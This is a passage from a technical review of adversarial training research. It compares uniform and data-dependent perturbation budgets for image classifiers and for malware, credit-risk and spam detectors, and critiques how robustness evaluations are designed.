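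Training on random noise can also overfit a network to one noise level. Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every training image. The network's loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and rose with stronger or weaker noise. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation almost always has nearly the same ℓ2 length, so the training images included hardly any smaller perturbations. With noise on every image, the best noise level gave 80.5% accuracy on corrupted images, less than the 83.4% from ℓ2 training. Leaving half the images unaltered reduced this overfitting, and RobustBench lists a network trained that way at about 85%, slightly above ℓ2 training.

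Kireev and colleagues also developed a form of training based on LPIPS. PAT has to find an altered image whose features have moved by a permitted amount. Their method instead perturbs the features directly, one layer at a time. This is a relaxation because the resulting combination of features may not match any real image. They report that the method is much faster than earlier LPIPS training and works at least as well on corruptions. Its gains add to those from AugMix, which trains on blends of differently altered copies of an image.

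Corruptions such as fog and blur are not chosen to fool a particular network, so results on them provide little evidence of robustness to an attacker who could search for the worst ones.

### Malware, loans and spam

Uniform budgets make even less sense for tabular data, where one column may hold an age and another a loan amount. Erdemir and colleagues compared uniform and data-dependent training on such data. Their main alternative to a uniform budget limits the Mahalanobis distance, which depends on the data's covariance matrix. One version computes the covariance only from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files, so perturbations can be larger in directions where those files naturally vary.

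Erdemir and colleagues chose the budgets so that the training perturbations had about the same average ℓ2 length under both constraints. They perturbed only the malicious or risky class, since a spammer wants to pass as a legitimate user and not the reverse.

The attacks in the main tests came from other researchers. The malware attacks added bytes to real Windows program files without breaking them. The loan attack altered the records of 155 bad credit risks, and the spam attack altered spammers' account data. The table gives the share of altered inputs that the detector still caught, first for uniform training and then for Mahalanobis training based on the imitated class.

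| Task | At the budget with the largest gain | At uniform training's best budget |
|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 86.3%, then 89.0% | 90.2%, then 90.7% |
| Credit risk | 66.4%, then 69.0% | 70.6%, then 71.0% |
| Twitter spam | 58.3%, then 67.9% | 89.6%, then 89.1% |

Mahalanobis training usually helps, but much of the gain disappears at the budget where uniform training does best. If a developer tuned both methods, Mahalanobis training would score 92.5% against 89.6% for uniform training on spam, and 90.9% against 90.2% on Windows malware. The result is better for malicious PDF files. Under an attack that adds, removes and swaps parts of each file, detection was 87.4% after uniform training and 92.9% after Mahalanobis training. Mahalanobis training also gave slightly higher accuracy on unaltered files.

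The credit results are weak evidence. A gain of 2.6 points is only about four of the 155 records. Because 70% of the applicants in the full dataset are good risks, a rule that approved everyone would be about as accurate on unaltered records as the ordinary network, which scored 69.7%.

### Which budget defined the test

A data-dependent defence can score well simply because the test uses the same weights as the defence. The main tests mostly avoid this, since no attack used the Mahalanobis constraint. But one defence in the malware experiment had a clear advantage because it trained only on the groups of features that the byte-adding attacks are known to change. At the largest budget, it caught 95.8% of the altered files, compared with 88.4% for uniform training and 89.0% for Mahalanobis training. That is a fair estimate of its detection rate if attackers keep using these methods, but it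 doesn't show how well the detector would handle changes to other features.

Training a defence with the same kind of feature weights as the attack doesn't guarantee a better score. The credit attack weights each feature by its correlation with the outcome, and a defence trained with weights of this kind was not consistently the best against it.

Erdemir and colleagues also attacked the spam detectors with uniform PGD, the attack that uniform training uses. Mahalanobis training still did better than uniform training, which is their strongest evidence that its benefit isn't confined to its own metric. With training perturbations of average length 0.3 and an attack at 0.5, the Mahalanobis-trained detector caught 61.8% of spammers, compared with 30.5% for the uniformly trained one.

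But even when the average lengths match, some Mahalanobis perturbations exceed the uniform limit, which could help the detector against larger attacks. A third detector, trained on perturbations that satisfied both limits, caught 47.9%, so only a little over half of the gain remains when no training perturbation may exceed the uniform limit. The original gap was under 5 points when the attack's budget was no larger than the training budget.

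The certified results show how much the test's budget matters. Erdemir and colleagues used two certification methods. One uses a linear programme to bound the network's output. The other, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the size of the majority. Both methods can use either a uniform or a Mahalanobis constraint.

| Method and constraint | Uniform training | Mahalanobis training | Gain in points |
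|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme, uniform | 34.7% | 43.0% | 8.2 |
| Linear programme, Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 81.3% | 1.1 |
| Smoothing, uniform | 51.0% | 61.8% | 10.8 |
| Smoothing, Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 90.1% | 23.7 |

The result rises from 51.0% for the uniform detector under uniform smoothing to 90.1% for the Mahalanobis detector under Mahalanobis smoothing, but this comparison changes both the training and the constraint. Under the uniform constraint, training accounts for only 10.8 of the 39 points. With the linear programme, changing the constraint matters far more than changing the training, so crediting the whole rise to training would overstate its effect.

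The paper's measure of realism has the same weakness. Erdemir and colleagues call altered spam accounts more realistic when the perturbations have a smaller Mahalanobis distance, and report an average squared distance of 1.28 for their method and 2.1 for the uniform method. A method that limits this distance should score well on this measure even if the accounts would not look real to a moderator.

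### Training that leaves important pixels alone

Redgrave and Czajka trained image classifiers with SIP-AT, a method that sets the perturbation budget to zero for the most important pixels. A person or another robust network provides a map of these pixels. The network's map marks the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for at least half of the gradient's total magnitude. Training perturbs only the unmarked values, by up to 8/255, so the classifier can keep using fine details of the object.

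Redgrave and Czajka tested the networks with AutoAttack at uniform budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 rather than on this restricted set, so the attacker could change the marked pixels too. They report higher accuracy on unaltered images and equal or better robust accuracy, with the largest gains at small budgets. An attack confined to the unmarked pixels would have been a much easier test and could have missed a weakness to changes in the marked pixels, which training had not altered.

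Why SIP-AT works is less clear. An earlier method called PART also aims to improve the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy, but it does nearly the opposite, reducing the budget outside the important regions. Both methods reduce the total perturbation used in training, which could raise ordinary accuracy wherever the reduction falls. SIP-AT also computes an ordinary perturbation first and then erases the part on the marked pixels, which usually leaves a weaker attack than one designed for the unmarked pixels. Training with randomly placed masks of the same size would help separate the effect of location from the effect of a weaker attack.

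The training budget can also vary between images. In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) give larger budgets to images that the network classifies confidently.

### A small change to a familiar attack

Robust networks can fail under a small change to a familiar attack, even without a new metric. *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) modifies FGSM, a one-step attack, by slightly transforming its perturbation before adding it to the image. Networks that did well against ordinary FGSM were vulnerable to this variant, including networks considered robust to AutoAttack. Amerehi and Healy warn that narrow tests can inflate robustness scores.

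The reason for the inflation depends on the size of the transformed perturbation. Shifting a pattern sideways by one pixel, for example, doesn't increase its ℓ∞ size. If the shifted pattern fools a network on an image for which AutoAttack found no adversarial example at the same budget, AutoAttack missed an error inside the permitted set, and the network's score was too high even under its own threat model. If the transformation makes the perturbation larger than the budget, the original score may be correct, and the failure shows that the network isn't robust to the larger change.
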